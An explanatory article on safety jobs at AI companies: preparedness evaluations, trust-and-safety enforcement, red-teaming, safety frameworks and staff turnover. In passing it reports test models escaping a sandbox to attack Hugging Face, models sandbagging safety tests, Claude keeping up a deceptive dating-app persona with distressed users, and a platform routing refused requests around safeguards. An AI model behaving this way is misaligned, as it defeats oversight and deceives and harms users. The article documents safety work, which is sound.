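# Safety jobs inside AI companies: what preparedness, trust-and-safety and red-team staff do, how they are hired, and why they leave

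## What counts as a safety job at an AI company?

A safety job at an AI company is one whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's own models could cause. The best-known are at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Safety jobs fall into three main groups. Preparedness staff forecast and measure whether a model could enable severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and specify the precautions. Trust-and-safety staff write the rules for a product's users, detect violations and act on them. Red-teamers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the company learns of weaknesses before attackers do.

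"Preparedness" is OpenAI's term, and other developers do equivalent work under other names. Some companies call trust and safety "safeguards" or "integrity". The job categories also overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced the company's Preparedness team in October 2023, included internal red-teaming in the team's responsibilities.

### Where each job enters a model's life

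Training a model begins with computers adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. Reinforcement learning later rewards it for completing tasks. Staff then test the model, and the company decides whether and how to release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) groups these steps into three stages: research, where the model runs only in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

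Preparedness staff start work while a model is still being trained. They run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform a task that would matter for severe harm. They test unfinished versions too, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that models under test had broken out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

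Red-teamers also work at this stage. They try to get the model to give answers it should refuse, and they attack the sandbox that contains it. Since the July breach, OpenAI has used teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months, according to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

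A model's access grows sharply during internal deployment. Employees can now let it use the wider internet, the company's Slack, its code repositories and its internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Much of the safety work at this stage is monitoring, which safety staff share with others. Under an arrangement OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors report likely breaches of a critical security boundary to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

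The company then decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model. Preparedness staff and red-teamers supply much of the evidence, and more senior people decide. OpenAI held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, at this stage in 2026.

Trust and safety staff do most of the safety work once a model is public. This is because, as OpenAI (2023) said in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, even extensive testing cannot predict every way people will abuse a product. Staff therefore investigate suspicious use, vet incoming reports and revise the usage policies based on what they find. They also work before launch, since the rules and detection tools need to be ready on the first day.

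### Where the three families came from

Trust and safety came to AI companies from internet platforms. The auction site eBay was an early user of the phrase, which *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* traces to a 1999 press release about eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". In 2002 eBay appointed a former federal prosecutor to run a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which tried to catch fraud before money passed from buyer to seller. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, early teams dealt with scams, spam, phishing and malware, and as social media spread from the mid-2000s, later teams became more involved in writing policies and building tools to enforce them.

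*From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”* (Guarna, 2026) gives a less flattering account of the same history. It studies eBay between 1995 and 2007 and concludes that the company developed central control of users to bring the site into line with corporate pressures as it went from startup to public company. The professional association's account is largely consistent with this, since it lists the threat to reputation and profits among the reasons companies invested in trust and safety. Trust-and-safety staff have protected the business as well as its users since the job was first named.

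The work carries over to chatbots fairly directly. Cryst and colleagues define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real harm, often by using products as their makers designed them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing email is abusing it in this way. But the company's own system produces the harmful text, whereas auction sites and social networks mostly carried what their users had written.

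Red-teaming is much older. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it from Prussian army war games in the early 19th century, through the RAND Corporation's simulations for the US government during the Cold War, to a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth. The school, which the Army set up after intelligence failures in Iraq, teaches officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. The practice also spread to computer security. In 1997, for example, the National Security Agency played the red team in a Department of Defense exercise with mock cyber attacks.

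People disagree about how much AI red-teamers should draw on this tradition, and the answer affects whom a company hires. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, because security red teams already have mature tools and methods, and people who test only the model tend to neglect the ordinary software around it. On that view, the natural recruit is a security professional who learns about AI. In 2023, OpenAI described an open call for experts in many domains to join its Red Teaming Network, which makes sense if the worry is what a model might tell someone attempting dangerous chemistry. The July 2026 breakout strengthens the argument for the security approach, since the weakness lay in the surrounding systems as much as in the model.

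Preparedness has the shortest history. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, under Aleksander Madry, to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. The team would also write and maintain a policy, which OpenAI at first called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. A recruiting post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, called it "our version of an RSP", or responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for the same sort of document. OpenAI explained its own choice of name by saying that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a large increase in scale. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, came out on 18 December 2023. It made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for reporting regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

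### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which precautions, and who decides. For example, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, begins by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold partly explains the division of labour inside the company, because scams and harassment campaigns fall far below it and trust-and-safety staff handle them.

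OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it could plausibly lead to severe harm in a way that can be measured, if nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools, and if the damage would be immediate or irreparable. In April 2025, three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

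For each area the framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that require added precautions. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach the "High" threshold is by being able to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. The 2025 text also commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

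OpenAI first applied the Critical label on 1 September 2026, to a model named Astra, in *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which, Constantin reports, dates from 2023. The 2025 version therefore shows how such a document works, but perhaps not the exact rules OpenAI's staff will apply next.

What counts as preparedness work can change when a company revises its framework. In 2023 OpenAI's list of risks included individualised persuasion. OpenAI ran a public contest that year for ideas about catastrophic misuse, and roughly 70% of entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. By April 2025 persuasion was no longer among the tracked areas, although nobody had shown that the risk had gone away. A preparedness specialist in persuasion would then have been working on a subject outside the framework.

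A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI had published two by July 2023, for the image generator DALL‑E 2 and for GPT‑4. The framework sets rules in advance for every model the company builds, while a system card covers one model or system and records what staff tested and found. Much of what outsiders know about the daily output of preparedness staff and red-teamers comes from these reports, which the employer writes.

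### Neighbouring jobs that companies also call safety

Alignment research aims to make models act as their developers and users intend. In 2023 OpenAI assigned it to a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and separate from Preparedness. In principle, an alignment researcher tries to change how a model behaves, while a preparedness researcher measures what it could do, including for someone who means harm.

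Information security staff protect the company's systems and above all its model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the company's safeguards. Until recently this job was easy to distinguish from safety work, because the intruders were people. Help Net Security describes an OpenAI scheme from August 2026 in which monitoring, alignment and security are three safeguards that reinforce one another, with security limiting what an AI system can access or affect. An engineer who builds a sandbox to contain an AI system is now doing safety work, whatever their department.

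Public policy staff deal with governments and argue for particular laws. Their work includes proposals such as the call for international standards on frontier AI reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Legal compliance staff make sure that the company meets the laws already in force. For that purpose, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework but, unlike that document, uses legal thresholds for the amount of computing involved. It also covers "harmful manipulation", which is closely related to the persuasion risk that had been dropped from the preparedness list, so the same concern can move from one department's documents to another's.

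### Why job titles mislead

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called him head of AI safety in the headline, head of the safeguards team in the line beneath it, and head of the safeguards research team in the article itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* gave his title correctly but described his team as the group responsible for keeping AI models safe. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither the head of safety nor in charge of the company's broader safeguards work.

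An earlier Anthropic post supports the correction, which needed checking because a company has an obvious interest in playing down the role of someone who leaves with a warning. The post, published well before the resignation, introduced the Safeguards Research Team, naming Sharma as leader and listing nine other members. The team worked on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), automated red-teaming and monitoring. The same post describes a separate and broader Safeguards organisation, which builds the deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the policies for users. Sharma ran a small research group that worked alongside this trust-and-safety operation. His job was still significant. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* reports that the letter lists defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism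 that went into production among his achievements.

Safety job titles at OpenAI are similarly confusing. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. At the time, Dylan Scandinaro was the head of Preparedness. By 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Saachi Jain "our head of safety".

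Team names are no more reliable. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that in each, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The two sides disagree on whether this is still a Preparedness team.

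Headcounts have the same weakness. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted the full-time safety staff at four leading developers, but according to a second-hand summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, her total came with no definition of a safety role. It may therefore combine alignment researchers, red-teamers, trust-and-safety staff and policy people.

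## What do people in preparedness jobs do?

Preparedness staff describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then test the model, specify safeguards and write up the evidence for the executives who decide on its release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out these steps in detail. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, but its safety news page, *Safety*, listed no new version in posts from 7 October to 9 November.

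### Describing the harm

Preparedness work starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause severe harm, and how. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the route to an attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This helps staff work out where an attacker would get stuck without help, because a model that solves that problem adds the most danger.

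The threat model also has to specify the attacker. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if experts could use it to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could complete the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. Staff need different tests for novices and experts because a clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique might help a novice a great deal but contain nothing new for an expert.

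OpenAI has advertised a separate job for this step, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, in a listing that was online in July 2026. The threat modeler writes threat models for misuse and for loss of control, where the AI system itself is the source of danger. They check that the company's evaluations cover the risks in those models, and they work with the biology and cyber leads to estimate how much risk would remain once safeguards are in place. They also explain to colleagues when and why an expensive precaution is necessary.

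### Designing and running the test

OpenAI uses two sorts of capability evaluation, scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated, and every model the framework covers goes through them before release. Staff decide in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and can include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI said in 2025 that it needed automated evaluations because it was releasing models more often.

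Part of a preparedness researcher's job is to judge how far to trust automated tests, which measure proxies. For example, staff can ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, but a good answer doesn't prove that the person reading it could carry the procedure out. In a posting for the role, OpenAI makes the holder responsible for the "scientific validity" of its capability evaluations and for designing new ones around realistic threat models.

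When they run the test, staff try to get the model's best performance, as a determined attacker would. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out. The model might also sandbag, which means it performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Staff then have to find a way around this or assume a cautious upper estimate.

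People disagree about how thoroughly a company should test its models. According to the Substack newsletter Obsolete, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased that OpenAI had updated the framework in 2025, but complained that it had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The new text mentions extra training as a suitable step when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, because outsiders could then do the training themselves.

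Staff may also have too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Anthropic has acknowledged the issue in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

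### A worked example: Claude and virology

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran in 2025 on acquiring biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic found the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

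Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a virology uplift trial. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial digest of the card, the control group's mean score was 0.27. The highest mean, 0.68, came from an agentic set-up, in which Mythos Preview carries out a long task with tools. If these scores are fractions of the available marks, as the digest's wording suggests, the best set-up earned about two and a half times as many marks as the control group.

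Anthropic also counted "critical failures", presumably mistakes serious enough to stop a plan from working. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, while those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The newer model was therefore more useful to a would-be attacker, but the average plan still had several serious flaws.

Preparedness staff also look at other evidence, because a trial like this can't settle whether a novice could make a weapon. In groups as small as those of 2025, one unusually able participant can shift the average a lot, and a written plan doesn't show the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

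The other biology results for Mythos Preview are mixed. The models Anthropic compared scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on long-form virology tasks, too close to the maximum to separate them well. They scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on the VCT, a harder set of virology questions, with Mythos Preview at or near the top. In a test of modelling how biological sequences relate to their function, its average score was above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in machine learning and biology, but it did not consistently match the 90th.

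Staff then compare the whole body of evidence with a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 card for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged, without relying on any single score, that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

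### From a score to a finding

At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a more in-depth investigation. It then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI's model Astra shows how quickly this can happen. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It settled on the Critical label less than four weeks later.

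Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in words rather than scores, so neither result corresponds directly to it. The perfect score is particularly hard to interpret because the model may be capable of more than the test can measure. Someone has to judge whether success in a test environment would carry over to a bank or a power grid.

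### Specifying safeguards and checking that they work

Preparedness staff begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. They list the ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure whether it works and what result would be good enough. All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk.

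The right safeguard depends on whether the danger comes from a user or from the model. If the danger is a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch the person in time, or that only trusted people have access. OpenAI relied partly on restricted access for Astra. At launch, users could have the model do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked more advanced uses such as creating exploits. It planned to open those uses to trusted users later. If the danger is that the model might cause harm by itself, the company would need to show, for instance, that the model lacks the necessary permissions or that human and AI overseers would stop it.

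Safeguards also have drawbacks, which some preparedness staff measure. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* posting, online in June 2026, describes a job studying classifiers, programs that sort requests into dangerous and harmless. Classifiers can be too strict and block a legitimate vaccine researcher, or too lax and let an attacker through. The data scientist looks for both kinds of error in usage patterns and customer complaints, and proposes changes to executives. Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in August 2026.

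Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Preparedness staff therefore need to know what competitors' models can do, as well as what OpenAI's can.

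### Writing the system card

The internal reports contain much of the material for the system card. For a major release, OpenAI has committed to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, the company must also describe the safeguards. It may summarise or remove details to protect safety or intellectual property, and readers often can't tell which reason applied. The card's writer has to explain a bioweapons test well enough for outsiders to assess it, without giving an attacker useful instructions.

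David Robinson, a senior OpenAI employee, led transparency work on the company's safety team until he resigned, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 October in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

Work on a system card continues after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, and six days later the company corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the correction changed how much text the model was reported to have been allowed to use, which affects how impressive a result is. In September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card saying that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

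A company can also decide that a release doesn't need a card. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier, it had released Deep Research, its web-research tool, weeks before publishing the safety report. As Obsolete pointed out, OpenAI did call that product a frontier model in the report. In October 2026 OpenAI covered another model, GPT‑6.1 Terra, in an addendum to Astra's card.

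### Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement

OpenAI divides much of the work by subject. In August 2026 it said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Biology and chemistry specialists have to test models for dangerous knowledge safely, which they can do partly by choosing less dangerous tasks that draw on related skills. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test in which the model predicts whether the protein shell of AAV, a virus widely used in gene therapy, will package properly. To test for chemical weapons knowledge, Anthropic had two experts with a background in chemical defence question Mythos Preview by hand.

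Cybersecurity specialists can run more realistic tests, because a model can attack a copy of a real system inside a sandbox. This realism is also hazardous, so they have to design the containment as carefully as the test. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began with models that OpenAI was testing.

The self-improvement specialist measures how AI affects the company's own research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to one-fifth of what it was in 2024. Both thresholds are hard to measure against a 2024 baseline because staff can't go back to working without the tools they have since adopted. OpenAI's *Researcher,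 Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness* job covers reducing the risks of self-improvement as well as researching them.

Preparedness specialists can sometimes avoid a difficult judgement by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That conclusion depends on the earlier assessment of Mythos 5 being sound.

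### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the same work

OpenAI's June 2026 data-scientist posting groups capability evaluation, internal red-teaming and mitigations under Preparedness. Anthropic assigns some of that work, building protections for released models, to its Safeguards organisation, which also handles trust and safety.

The companies also divide the subjects differently. The evaluations that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.8 under its Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They did not cover cybersecurity, though Anthropic tests for it and reports the results. OpenAI includes cybersecurity among its three tracked areas. In 2025 it placed several dangers linked to misalignment, such as undermining safeguards, in a lower tier for further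 research. By July 2026, however, its threat-modeler posting included tracking models' "misalignment propensities" in the Preparedness team's work.

Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls critical capability levels. Less is known about how the company divides the tasks among its staff. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the four other developers it covered. Designing experiments with human participants may have been a larger part of the job at Anthropic, although outside suppliers provided the participants and the grading.

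### OpenAI's heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads since October 2023. The first, the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, held the post for about nine months, until OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that safety remained a related part of his new job. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the post's influence depended heavily on who held it.

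Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to get back to building things. OpenAI published the second version of the framework, which he had helped prepare, the day after his announcement. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, handled all the governance.

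The post then appears to have been empty for about ten months. On 27 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised it on X, warning that "this will be a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". He listed users' mental health and cybersecurity among the challenges. The formal posting, *Head of Preparedness*, is narrower. It describes someone who would lead the company's work on severe harm, with a small team to build evaluations, threat models and mitigations, and gives cyber and biology as examples of the major risk areas.

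Much of the job described in the posting would also depend on other people. The head would "guide" the interpretation of results and ensure that the findings informed launch decisions, a smaller role than making those decisions. They would have to work with research, engineering, product and policy-enforcement teams to put the framework into practice. OpenAI wanted someone who could balance scientific depth with "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines".

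Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025 and was previously a product manager at Google DeepMind (Mint, *'Things to move fast'*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met and said they would work closely on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to deal with them.

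Scandinaro held the post in July 2026, but it is unclear whether he still does. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the Preparedness team still existed and that the leaders for its main risk areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The spokesperson did not name a head of Preparedness. Scandinaro may have left the role, or he may have kept the title while the risk-area leaders reported to Jain.

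## What do people in trust-and-safety jobs do?

Anthropic's trust-and-safety department, Safeguards, employs people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Many specialise in a single kind of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising for analysts in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, among other fields. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm to help the company find the right candidates.

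### Writing the rules

Product policy staff write the usage rules and have to define where acceptable use ends. For example, a rule against extremist propaganda needs to let a historian get help analysing a recruitment speech. Anthropic's *Head of Policy Design Societal Harms* posting describes a manager whose teams cover radicalisation, child safety, user well-being, harmful manipulation and election integrity.

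Trust-and-safety staff have to keep revising the rules as new products and new kinds of abuse appear. A job posting called *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design*, which appears to be Anthropic's, lists duties that include drafting policies for new capabilities, designing tests of how the model performs in the manager's field, and looking for gaps in existing policies. The manager also reads flagged content, because real cases show where a rule is ambiguous.

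Other policy staff review products before launch. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager Product Risk* works with product, legal, public policy and engineering teams to learn about upcoming features and anticipate how people might misuse them. This work can put policy staff at odds with the company's plans. One OpenAI policy executive opposed a planned adult-content feature before the company dismissed her, for reasons the two sides dispute.

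### Building the detectors

Detection engineers build the software that finds violations. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) describes people who develop classifiers and generate artificial examples to train them on. They also build systems that combine signals from many exchanges, because some misuse can't be detected from a single message. An influence campaign, for instance, may consist of hundreds of requests for ordinary-looking news articles. The same engineers defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it.

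A separate Anthropic posting is for a software engineer who builds systems to monitor businesses that connect their own products to Claude through its API, or programming interface. These systems may act against a business automatically, and they pass cases to analysts for manual review. The engineer also reports patterns of abuse to researchers, who can train later models to resist them.

### Reviewing cases and banning accounts

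Enforcement analysts decide what to do about accounts that the detectors flag. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) job, the analyst reviews suspected cyberattacks and malware development, records a decision, and escalates cases that are new, ambiguous or severe. The analyst needs to know how attackers work, because a criminal and a professional security tester may ask for the same code. Analysts may have to handle escalations on weekends and holidays.

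Analysts' decisions also show the policy team where the rules have gaps and engineers where the classifiers make mistakes. Engineers use this information to reduce both false alarms and missed violations. A false alarm can lead an analyst to read an innocent person's conversation.

Banned users often come back under another name. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst Ban Evasion Recidivism* posting describes a job linking new accounts to old ones and closing off the ways people re-register. In the posting, Anthropic writes that a ban does not count as enforcement if someone can get around it in five minutes.

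### Investigating organised misuse

Investigators look for the people and networks behind an account. Anthropic's *Technical Influence Operations Threat Investigator* searches large datasets for coordinated behaviour, links it to activity on social media and messaging services, and tries to identify who is responsible. They write an intelligence report and help the policy and enforcement teams decide on a response. The investigator also deals with government agencies, other platforms and academic researchers.

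Anthropic's investigators belong to its Threat Intelligence team. The team's head, Jacob Klein, previously built the trust-and-safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. His team also looks for new ways around Anthropic's safeguards, which is a form of red-teaming.

OpenAI has misuse investigators in at least two departments. Its *Technical Abuse Investigator* job is on the Intelligence and Investigations team, which detects and disrupts misuse, particularly when the harm is critical or new. Its *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job is in Security, on a team that pursues adversaries who try to break into the company's systems or misuse its models. Some investigators also work on preparedness subjects. For example, OpenAI has advertised for an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*.

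### Child safety and user well-being

Child-safety staff combine several of these jobs. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) runs the queues for reviewing sexual abuse and exploitation material, checks the reviewers' accuracy, and decides difficult cases. The analyst also coordinates the reports the company must make to outside bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI listed a job for a child-safety investigator, *Abuse Investigator* (2026), in June 2026.

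Anthropic prefers child-safety candidates who have worked with hash-matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Social platforms have relied on it for years. But it can't recognise newly generated images or written descriptions of abuse, so an AI company needs other ways to find them.

Well-being specialists deal with harm to users and other people in their lives. Anthropic's *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse* posting covers trafficking, sextortion, image-based sexual abuse, bullying and harassment. The analyst sets up detection and review, and works out whom the company should contact when someone is in danger offline. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, User Well-being* posting, which was online until July 2025, described a job developing policies and advising on safety interventions.

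### From a blocked request to a published report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that probably involved most of these jobs. The company doesn't say which employee did what, but its job postings give a good indication.

In May 2026, a biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to study changes that could help it spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Policy staff would have decided to prohibit this sort of work, and detection engineers would have built the classifier.

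Someone then reviewed the case, which is an enforcement analyst's job. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this worrying enough to start a threat investigation, although the classifier had blocked every related exchange and the reviewer could reasonably have taken the case no further.

The investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through the United States, and hid the researchers' conversations by using a zero-data-retention service, which doesn't store them. But its developers had also used Claude through other accounts to build it. They had designed it so that any request Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model.

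Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. An enforcement analyst could ban the accounts, while an investigator's job includes contacting governments and other companies.

The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, they were developing the platform from consumer subscriptions opened under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through services that stored no data. The ban-evasion analyst works on this problem. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them and using what it learned to improve detection.

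Anthropic published the case in September without naming the institutions or countries. The scientists might have been working on vaccines or treatments, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The account comes entirely from the company, so outsiders can't easily check whether it judged the research fairly. Still, Anthropic had little reason to invent the operator's quick return, because it makes the company's enforcement look weak.

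### What changed when the work moved to chatbots

Users of a social platform can report other people's harmful posts, but usually only the user reads a conversation with a chatbot, so an AI company depends much more on its own detectors. Its staff may also have to read things that the user expected nobody to see.

AI companies can see some abuse earlier than social media sites do. Anthropic says a social media site usually finds an influence operation once its content is circulating, whereas an AI company may see people planning it and writing the material. The AI company then can't follow the content after it goes out, but outsiders can report what they find. After a tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose material was already airing daily on a local radio station.

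The company's own model may also harm the victim. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a China-based studio was using Claude to play people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 of these invented characters. Some users told the characters about serious illnesses or acute distress. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A social network could have dealt with a human scammer by removing the account, but Anthropic also has to consider why its model went along with the deception, so Safeguards staff contribute to training as well as enforcement.

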